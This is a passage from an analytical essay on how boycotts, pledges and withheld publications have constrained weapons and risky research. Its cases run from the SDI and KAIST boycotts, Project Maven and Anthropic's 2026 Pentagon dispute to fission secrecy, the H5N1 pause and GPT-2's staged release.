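From the start, the organisers sought to undermine SDI's political support as well as deprive it of staff. The first Cornell petition called scientists' participation crucial both to the programme and to its "political acceptance". Kogut told The Christian Science Monitor that if the campaign slowed SDI's growth, Congress would have time to reassess the programme and would abandon it. *Discursive Choices*, a later study of the boycott, treats it as a social movement that crossed the boundary between science and politics.

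Whether signers would otherwise have worked on the programme matters much less when a pledge works by persuasion. A physicist who would never have taken SDI money doesn't reduce the supply of researchers by signing, but her name may still influence a senator who wants to know what physicists think. Because the pledge asked people to give something up, it may also have carried more weight than an ordinary petition.

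Congress gave SDI less than the administration requested, by 19% in fiscal 1985, 22% in 1986 and 35% in 1987, calculated from the budget figures in Physics Today's *SDI*. The pledge cannot have caused the first cut, since Congress made it in 1984. It could have contributed to the largest cut, which came after the organisers presented their signatures at a Washington press conference in May 1986. But so could many other things. That same month 49 senators signed a letter complaining that the programme was rushing towards a decision, a panel of computer experts had concluded that reliable software for it was almost impossible to write, and money was tight. A congressional aide told Science for the People that he could not separate the boycott's influence from the rest, though he thought that "it all adds up".

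The 1987 cut came to almost $1.9 billion. If the pledge was responsible for just one per cent of that, it cost SDI about $19 million, roughly the value of all the university contracts that GAO had found for 1985, when the boycott began. The programme still grew from $1.62 billion in 1985 to $3.53 billion in 1987, so if the boycott constrained SDI, it did so by slowing its growth.

### Academic freedom and pressure to sign

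Some people who disliked SDI also disliked the boycott. Ruina wrote in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* that he was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but did not want professors to press one another over which sponsors to accept. He argued that academics properly judge the quality of each other's research, but harm the university when they also judge whose cause is just. *Against research*, in The Christian Science Monitor, made a different complaint. It found refusing to build a killer weapon understandable, but not refusing to study a non-nuclear shield.

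In *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, Siekevitz replied that politics was already involved, because the administration and Congress had decided to fund this research rather than something else. He argued that scientists were free to refuse "political money" and to tell their colleagues why. He agreed that organised pressure could damage universities but thought an uncontrolled nuclear arms race might destroy them.

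It is unclear how much pressure there was. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, saw no real threat to anyone who wanted SDI work. He said some opponents had at first hoped to ban SDI work from the campus but gave up the idea because a ban would set a dangerous precedent.

Ruina's objection is a problem for anyone who hopes that a pledge will cause a shortage of staff. A pledge that nobody feels pressure to sign will mostly attract people who would have refused the work anyway. To take researchers away from a programme, it has to change the minds of people who were inclined to join, and disapproval from colleagues is one of the few ways to do that. Argument is another, and Ruina did not object to colleagues who only explained why they thought SDI would fail.

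### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, one of South Korea's leading universities, opened a military AI research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean media suggested the centre was working on armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). On 4 April more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of the whole university. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

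The boycott of KAIST ended quickly, as Conn (2018) records in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*. By the next day, KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, had declared that the institute had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, the Australian professor who organised the boycott, at first thought the statement left some questions unanswered (Crowder 2018, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). He consulted the other signatories, and by 9 April they had called off the boycott.

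The signatories threatened to withhold visits and joint research, which mattered to people all over the university. The threat did not depend on leaving the centre short of staff, since none of the signatories worked in South Korea and few are likely to have considered a job there. Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought it "a bit extreme" to punish an entire university for one laboratory. But targeting the whole university gave the threat much of its force, because the president then had a reason to answer for the centre. He could also meet the demand with a public statement, whereas SDI's managers could have satisfied their boycotters only by abandoning the programme.

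The boycott probably produced the statement, because the researchers had asked for the same assurance beforehand without getting it. It is much less clear that the boycott changed the centre's research. Shin said he was *reaffirming* KAIST's position, and the university had vehemently denied any interest in autonomous weapons when Times Higher Education contacted it. KAIST gave up nothing if that denial was true, but it may have dropped or redefined a project if the Korean press reports were right. An armed drone whose operator approves each target, for instance, would arguably keep a human in control.

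The signatories accepted Shin's word and did not mention any inspection in their announcement. His promise may still have made it more embarrassing for KAIST to start such work later. But the promise did not cover Hanwha, which could continue alone or find another partner. The boycotters said Hanwha already made a fully autonomous sentry robot.

### Promises that wait for enough signatures

A researcher who refuses work alone may lose a grant or a job while someone else continues the project. A *conditional pledge* is meant to remove that risk by taking effect only once enough other people have made it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, a proposal posted online in 2026, suggests one for employees of leading AI developers. Each would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each of these companies signed. The proposal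 leaves both numbers open. Its provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

A website would check that signatories worked where they claimed and keep their names secret until enough people had signed. Until then, it would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the company, so employees could see whether the halt was close and the public could see how many employees were prepared to take a personal risk. During the halt, signatories might use leave, walk out against their employer's wishes, or come to work and do only safety research.

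Protests at Google and OpenAI each put pressure on a single employer, whose rivals could carry on. Under the conditional pledge, employees at all seven companies would stop together, so no company on the list would be the only one to lose staff. But if too few people signed at even one company, such as xAI, to meet the threshold, nobody at any of the seven would have to stop. Developers not on the list could keep working even if the pledge took effect.

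If N were 100 and exactly 100 researchers signed at each company, a developer with 200 researchers would lose half of them, while one with 2,000 would lose 5%. Setting N as a percentage of each company's researchers would spread the loss more evenly, but someone would have to decide which employees count as researchers.

A threshold of N signatures does not remove the selection effect either. The promise covers only work that advances AI models, so a member of a safety team could sign it without giving up anything. If many signatures came from such people, the company would lose little when the halt began. Counting only people who train or design models would prevent this but make the threshold harder to reach.

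A temporary halt suits the labour argument in one respect, because a company can replace a specialist in a few years but probably not in three months. However, everyone can return after K months, and the company may have lost only time.

Nobody knows how many employees would sign. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which the proposal cites, 73% of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled biological weapons. But the physicists' views on SDI research suggest that concern does not reliably predict who will stop working. The proposal's first step is therefore another survey, asking employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and what would prevent them. Some signatories could lose their jobs. Foreign staff in the United States on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal.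 Even verifying a signatory's work email address could reveal her to her employer.

AI systems that do research could weaken the threat further. One commenter on the proposal suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that the companies still needed their staff and that a walkout would slow them down, but agreed that the chance for a major impact might be disappearing. In the earlier example, random signing left 80 willing people for 100 posts. If AI systems did a quarter of the work, the programme would need only 75 people, and the same 600 signatures would no longer cause a shortage.

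Automation could have the opposite effect if it removes the easy jobs first. Suppose the programme needed only ten people, but only twelve in the world could do the remaining work. Three refusals would then leave it short, whereas in the original example more than 100 otherwise willing people had to refuse. Refusals would have this greater effect only until AI systems could do those ten jobs too.

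## Military AI contracts and the rivals who take them

A weapons programme may have to find dozens of new researchers if people refuse to work on it, but an army whose supplier refuses may need only one other company. *Replacement* occurs when an outsider makes the sale, or does the work, that a signatory refused. If a rival offers an equally good product on the same terms and without delay, the signatory loses a contract and the buyer is no worse off.

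Suppose four companies could supply an army with an AI model, and each has a 70% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the army has about a 76% chance of getting its model even though each company would probably refuse. One company's refusal keeps the model from the army only if the other three also refuse, which has a probability of 0.7³, or about 34%. With eight possible suppliers, the other seven would all have to refuse, and the probability falls to 0.7⁷, or about 8%.

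If the four companies agreed to act together, and the group was as likely to refuse as each company had been alone, the chance that the army would find no seller among them would rise from 24% to 70%. If the agreement held only half the time, the chance would be 47%. But if one company is certain to sell, the chance is zero, however firmly the other three refuse.

The first refusal may change the 70% chance that each of the other three companies refuses. If it has no effect, the chance that all three refuse is still 34%. If it emboldens them and each becomes 90% likely to refuse, that chance rises to 73%. If they see a chance to take the contract or fear punishment, and each becomes only 40% likely to refuse, it falls to 6%.

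### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google said the contract was worth about $9 million. Internal emails gave a figure of $15 million, which could rise to $250 million, SiliconANGLE (2018) reported, and executives saw the contract as a way into much larger deals. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, and some resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff there would be "no follow-on to Maven" after March 2019, according to Fortune (2018).

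Google then published AI principles that amounted to a pledge not to work on weapons, on other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or on surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It did not promise to give up military work. On the day of Greene's announcement, The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not ruled out other military AI contracts.

Microsoft took on Maven work worth $30 million in 2019, and Amazon took on another $20 million in 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics. PBS News Hour reported that both companies, along with IBM, had competed for the original project, so they wanted the work before Google gave it up. Google kept working until March 2019, so any gap before Microsoft started lasted nine months at most. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became the programme's best-known contractor. Other companies analysed the footage after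 Google's refusal, and there is little sign that the refusal affected how much footage the Pentagon could analyse.

Google also abandoned its promise. In February 2025 it removed the passage on weapons and surveillance, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had also signed the 2018 autonomous weapons pledge. By December 2025 Google's Gemini model powered GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. If competition was the real reason, rivals outside the pledge had changed a signatory's conduct, much as Russia's mines led its neighbours to leave the Ottawa treaty.

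### Anthropic's refusal

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Anthropic's model, Claude, was already running on classified networks, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

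In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

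Anthropic had promised less than the signatories of the 2018 weapons pledge. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei supported partly autonomous weapons and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability.

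The Pentagon had a willing supplier before Anthropic refused. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a 23 February report that xAI had agreed to let its Grok model be used in classified systems. OpenAI reached an agreement within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. Google followed in late April. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, dated 1 May, lists eight suppliers for its classified networks, including Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Reflection, which had not yet released a model. Stone's (2026) *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* reports that generals and investors were also calling small defence AI firms.

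The Pentagon took longer than planned to switch. On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the classified work had moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Palantir's technology chief said in October that the Pentagon had finished replacing Anthropic, with no operational impact. Both men had reasons to play down the disruption. But Amodei had offered to keep supplying Claude, on Anthropic's terms, until another provider was ready, so the refusal was never likely to leave the Pentagon without a model.

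The dispute may also have made later refusals less effective. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it, and the Pentagon now has several suppliers. Warren was concerned by reports that officials hoped the new deals with Anthropic's rivals would push the company to drop its limits.

### Who should decide what an army may do with AI

The Pentagon argued that it must make its own national-security decisions and use Claude as it saw fit (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026, *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*). Elected officials and courts are already responsible for making and enforcing the laws that limit what armed forces may do. A company that adds its own limits puts the judgement of its unelected executives above theirs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a related point when he said it was "bad for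 society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power (Fortune, 2026).

Michael also worried about reliability. He wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could change the model's safeguards and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

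Amodei replied that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. That is hard to reconcile with the press reports, though Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor.

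OpenAI agreed that the military needed strong AI models but said that contract terms and technical controls could protect limits much like Anthropic's. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

The harder a supplier is to replace, the more its limits take decisions away from the government. If Anthropic were the only company able to supply a useful model, its terms would in practice become military policy, and the democratic objection would be strong. With eight suppliers, the government can buy elsewhere, and Anthropic decides only what it sells itself. A refusal is therefore hardest to defend on democratic grounds when it has the most power over the buyer.

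### What the courts have decided

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of them. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that she ruled the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but could not tell contractors to cut unrelated ties with Anthropic to punish the company for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

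On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails. The majority held that a supplier needs no bad motive to create such a risk, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". It also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering only deliberate subversion. She warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

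On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

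By refusing first, Anthropic gave the Pentagon an occasion to show other suppliers what could happen if they refused too. They now have to consider the risk of designation as well as the lost sale. If that risk lowered each company's chance of refusing from 70% to 50%, the chance that all four in the earlier example refused would fall from 24% to about 6%.

### Whether the refusal changed the rivals' terms

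The rivals took the work, but at least two of them also accepted contract language about the uses that Anthropic had ruled out. If they would not otherwise have asked for that language, Anthropic's refusal constrained them even though it did not stop the sale.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract, as amended in March 2026 | Google's contract, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
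| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight |
| Safeguards in the model | Anthropic sets them | OpenAI sets them | The government can ask Google to adjust them |

The surveillance clause is the best evidence of influence. The wording OpenAI published on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not mention data the government buys. Amodei had complained about such purchases two days earlier. After customers boycotted ChatGPT and some employees protested, Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on deliberate surveillance using purchased data and said that intelligence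 agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.

OpenAI says it already shared Anthropic's two limits, so it might have sought some protection anyway. But it signed without the clause on purchased data, then obtained that clause within days of the criticism. Without Anthropic's refusal, far fewer people would have compared the two companies' terms.

The weapons clause changes less, because it forbids OpenAI's models from directing weapons only where existing rules already require human control. Warren notes that no law bans the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon can interpret. OpenAI says the contract locks in today's laws and policies, so later changes to them would not loosen it. The published extract gives the directive's date as January 2023, but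 its general reference to law and policy is undated.

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. It runs the model in the cloud, where it controls the safety filters and can check for misuse, and does not install it on devices such as drones. This hinders some uses, but perhaps does not limit the Pentagon much yet. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher who said that current language models are too big and slow to run on a drone anyway.

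OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. But cutting off a model in military use is exactly what Michael said he feared Anthropic would do. While the appeals court's ruling stands, OpenAI would have to weigh the risk of a similar designation before ending the contract.

Google's terms are weaker still. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google's contract lacks even the surveillance guarantee that OpenAI seemed to have obtained, and that Google must remove safeguards that block lawful uses. Google also cannot see what users do with Gemini on networks cut off from the internet. Google signed two months after OpenAI and its deal drew less public criticism, so public pressure may explain why OpenAI's terms are stronger. But two contracts are too few to show this, and outsiders have seen only parts of them. Warren asked Hegseth whether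 any of the eight suppliers had received terms that the Pentagon denied to Anthropic.

Google had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, but told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was withdrawing. It officially cited a lack of resources. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

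Google withdrew two weeks before Anthropic's refusal, so the refusal cannot explain the withdrawal. Google's 2018 principles might explain it. The company had deleted the promise about weapons a year before it withdrew, but some of its reviewers may still have applied the same standard. A publicity motive is unlikely, because Google gave a dull public reason when an ethical one might have won it praise from its staff. But it may have chosen that reason to avoid offending the Pentagon while it negotiated a larger deal. Its withdrawal did not prevent other contestants from building the controls.

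### Why employees won in 2018 and mostly lost in 2026

As Anthropic's deadline approached, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies' leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The signatories thought the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that its rival would accept the terms first. They argued that this could work only while the companies and their staff were unsure of one another's positions, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*.

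They were trying to get the companies to decide jointly rather than independently, which in the four-company example raises the chance of shutting out the buyer from 24% to 70%. But xAI had already agreed to supply the Pentagon. If Google and OpenAI had known where everyone stood, they would have seen that a joint refusal could not keep AI models from the military, though it might still have affected the terms or the quality of what the Pentagon could buy.

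TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the letter eventually had nearly a thousand signatures. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had almost 200,000 employees, so the signatories were about 0.5 per cent of the two companies' combined workforce, though probably a larger share of the people who build AI models. The signatories asked their employers to refuse but did not promise to stop working themselves, so the letter was not a pledge.

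In April more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject all classified work. Google confirmed its deal the next day. Signatures later grew to around 1,000, far fewer than the roughly 4,000 on the Maven petition.

Refusing military work had also become more expensive. In 2018 Google gave up a contract worth at most $15 million, and the hope of more, but it kept winning other Pentagon business, including a share of a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in December 2022. By April 2026 Google's managers had seen the Pentagon try to drive Anthropic out of military supply chains. They could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms.

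Employees had less leverage over this deal because Google sold the Pentagon access to Gemini, a model it had already built for general use, and didn't need a team of engineers to agree to do military work. The Pentagon kept that access after two employees left over the military contracts. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined the company to work on electricity grids. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director had left in June.

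A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that managers hoped AI might replace some engineers. She said Google also shut down its internal social network and many mailing lists after 2018, which made it harder to organise. According to the DeepMind researcher, many staff did not know about the Pentagon deal because the company never clearly announced it to them. Alex Turner recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and that it then quietly signed.

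At OpenAI, by contrast, Altman announced the deal at once, and employees could object while customers were cancelling their subscriptions. The employees and customers did not stop the sale, but OpenAI renegotiated the surveillance terms within days.

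## What withheld publications keep from outsiders

Publishing a result gives it to every outsider at once, so scientists who feared what others would do with a discovery have sometimes kept it out of the journals. Outsiders then have to repeat the work themselves, and may lose time on a wrong approach or never start.

Withholding a result works only if outsiders would find it hard to get the result themselves. If a rival laboratory needs nine months to make the same measurement, withholding it delays that laboratory by nine months at most. Nearly everyone who knows the result must also keep quiet, because a single publication makes it available to everybody. If ten groups know it and each has a 95% chance of staying silent, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 20 groups it falls to 36%. Finally, the silence must not arouse suspicion. When a busy field suddenly stops publishing,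 outsiders may guess that its members have found something important.

### Fission in 1939

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons to split other nuclei, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions for years. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that in 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. His British colleagues disliked scientific secrecy and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work.

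On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group studying fission in Paris. He said that physicists might need to stop publishing if fission released neutrons, and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. No cable came in the following weeks. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was also working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. In March the Paris group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

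The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, but Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to have *Physical Review* delay their papers. Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which was the crucial number. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate.

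Joliot-Curie refused in the first week of April. According to Weart, he believed in open science and doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented agreement that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought that manuscripts circulating in four countries would reach Germany anyway. The secret seemed to be out already, because an American press release had wrongly implied that the Washington group had announced the discovery. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a single letter in *Physical Review*, but the French team later recalled all these reasons.

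The American scientists' restraint had not kept the Paris group from publishing, so the Columbia group gave up and published too. On 22 April *Nature* printed the Paris group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it.

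Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success". Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the neutron experiment in early 1939, so they could have gained some time, but probably not much. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and the historian David Holloway notes in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that physicists in several countries were following the same lines of research.

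### The agreement of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while Americans mostly continued. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor, and in May 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay his. Turner had predicted that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later called plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb.

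On 15 June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that process because they had not noticed its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. A month later the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested a similar route to a bomb in a secret report, though his route ended one element before plutonium.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, used his new position on a National Research Council committee to ask the editors of American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would circulate sensitive papers privately and publish them later with their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit. Weart reports that within weeks the committee had stopped publication of every sensitive American paper on fission, without government help. As the German army was defeating France, Ernest Lawrence, the head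 of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

Breit needed only a few editors to agree, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory. Once the editors had joined, an American physicist who disliked secrecy could not easily publish, even if he had promised nothing himself. But the scheme could not stop journals in countries that stayed out from publishing.

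### The withheld measurement of carbon

The most famous result that the Americans withheld was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but agreed when a senior colleague made the same request.

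In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured a much higher neutron absorption in graphite than the unpublished American figure and concluded that graphite would not work as a moderator. Germany relied on heavy water instead and never obtained enough. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examined the German reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, and dispute this. Fermi's figure for how readily a carbon atom absorbs neutrons was 3.0 millibarns. Bothe's was 7.5, just below the 7.8 that a German colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. Bothe's graphite contained about seven boron atoms per million. A boron atom is roughly 200,000 times as likely as a carbon atom to absorb a neutron, so the boron was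 absorbing more neutrons than the carbon.

Fermi's figure might have alerted Bothe to the impurity. Werner Heisenberg had predicted the same value from theory, but Bothe trusted his own experiment, and a rival measurement would have been harder to dismiss. However, the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle found the boron impurity within months. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew about the impurity and rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon "practically impossible" to produce.

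The Americans solved that problem with an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American coke had ended in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of coke of every kind. Publication might therefore have saved German physicists a few months of confusion, but it would not have given them the raw material. Fermi's experiment was also flawed. Park and colleagues think he got such a low figure "almost certainly by mistake", and the Americans got 4.9 when they repeated the measurement in 1942.

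Germany's failure to build a bomb does not show that secrecy worked. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns that the failure is not even strong evidence that the Germans knew nothing of the Allied project. *New report* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reasonably judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because that project was far behind for other reasons.

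### What the missing papers told Flerov

In the Soviet Union, the absence of American papers itself revealed information. Georgy Flerov, a young nuclear physicist, wanted his country to resume the fission research it had suspended when Germany invaded in 1941, but he could not persuade his colleagues or officials. He then noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

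The letter was probably not decisive. Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations helped start the British bomb project, reviewed Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995 and thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. In October 1941, a Soviet spy had already sent Moscow a British report that said a bomb was feasible and estimated how long it would take to build. Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview that officials did nothing with the report at first because the German army was approaching Moscow and the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after intelligence about German research had also arrived.

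Flerov could infer from the missing papers that a project existed, but not how to build a bomb. Soviet physicists had already learned more from papers that were published. Peierls had wondered whether to publish a paper on how much uranium would sustain a chain reaction, but he published it. Two Soviet physicists used it to calculate that about ten kilograms would be enough for a bomb, though the German invasion interrupted their work.

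### The influenza pause of 2012

Biologists have found it even harder to keep their findings secret. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), the National Research Council counted more than 10,000 life sciences journals and considered it unrealistic for a few countries to keep biological knowledge to themselves. It also noted that about half the technical staff at the US National Institutes of Health were not American citizens.

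In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, finished studying whether H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. In December a US government advisory board asked them and the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board wanted officials to give the full papers to scientists and health agencies that needed them, much as Szilard had wanted laboratories to exchange manuscripts. Officials found no workable way to do this. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full by June.

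On 20 January 2012, while that dispute continued, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day moratorium on research of this kind. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and others discuss the risks. They later extended the pause, and ended it on 23 January 2013. They told colleagues not to restart where governments had not yet decided on their rules, which ruled out work in the United States and in US-funded laboratories elsewhere.

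The pause delayed new results but could not hide that the two teams had succeeded, because Fouchier had described his findings at a conference in 2011. There were also few outsiders to constrain, because the signatories ran many of the leading influenza laboratories and most others lacked the expensive containment the work required. The pause most clearly affected junior researchers in the signatories' own laboratories, who had not signed but had to put their experiments aside. No outsider seems to have publicly reported dropping an experiment because of the pause.

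Government restrictions later covered many more people than the influenza pause had. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he published. The US government introduced a review of potentially dangerous research in March 2012 and special funding rules for H5N1 work in February 2013. In October 2014 it halted new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The halt lasted until December 2017 and covered coronavirus researchers, whom nobody had asked to join the influenza pause. But several accidents in federal laboratories had alarmed officials earlier in 2014, so the government might have halted funding even without the scientists' example.

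### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in fairly convincing prose. OpenAI published a paper about the model but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to produce misleading news, spam or fake messages. It had not promised to withhold the model permanently, and it released larger versions in May and August while it and others studied the risks.

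Outsiders had the GPT-2 paper, so they needed only data, computing power and some skill to rebuild the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own copy and announced in June that he would release it on 1 July. After talking to OpenAI staff and others, he decided not to. He still did not think GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he wrote that developers needed to get used to releasing models cautiously before somebody built a dangerous one.

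OpenAI's restraint constrained Leahy, because he publicly announced a release and then cancelled it, citing the norm. He gave up less than he had expected, since his copy was weaker than the original. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a model the same size as the full GPT-2. They had used about $50,000 of computing and argued that many other people could do the same. Leahy's decision had kept such a model from the public for about seven weeks. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

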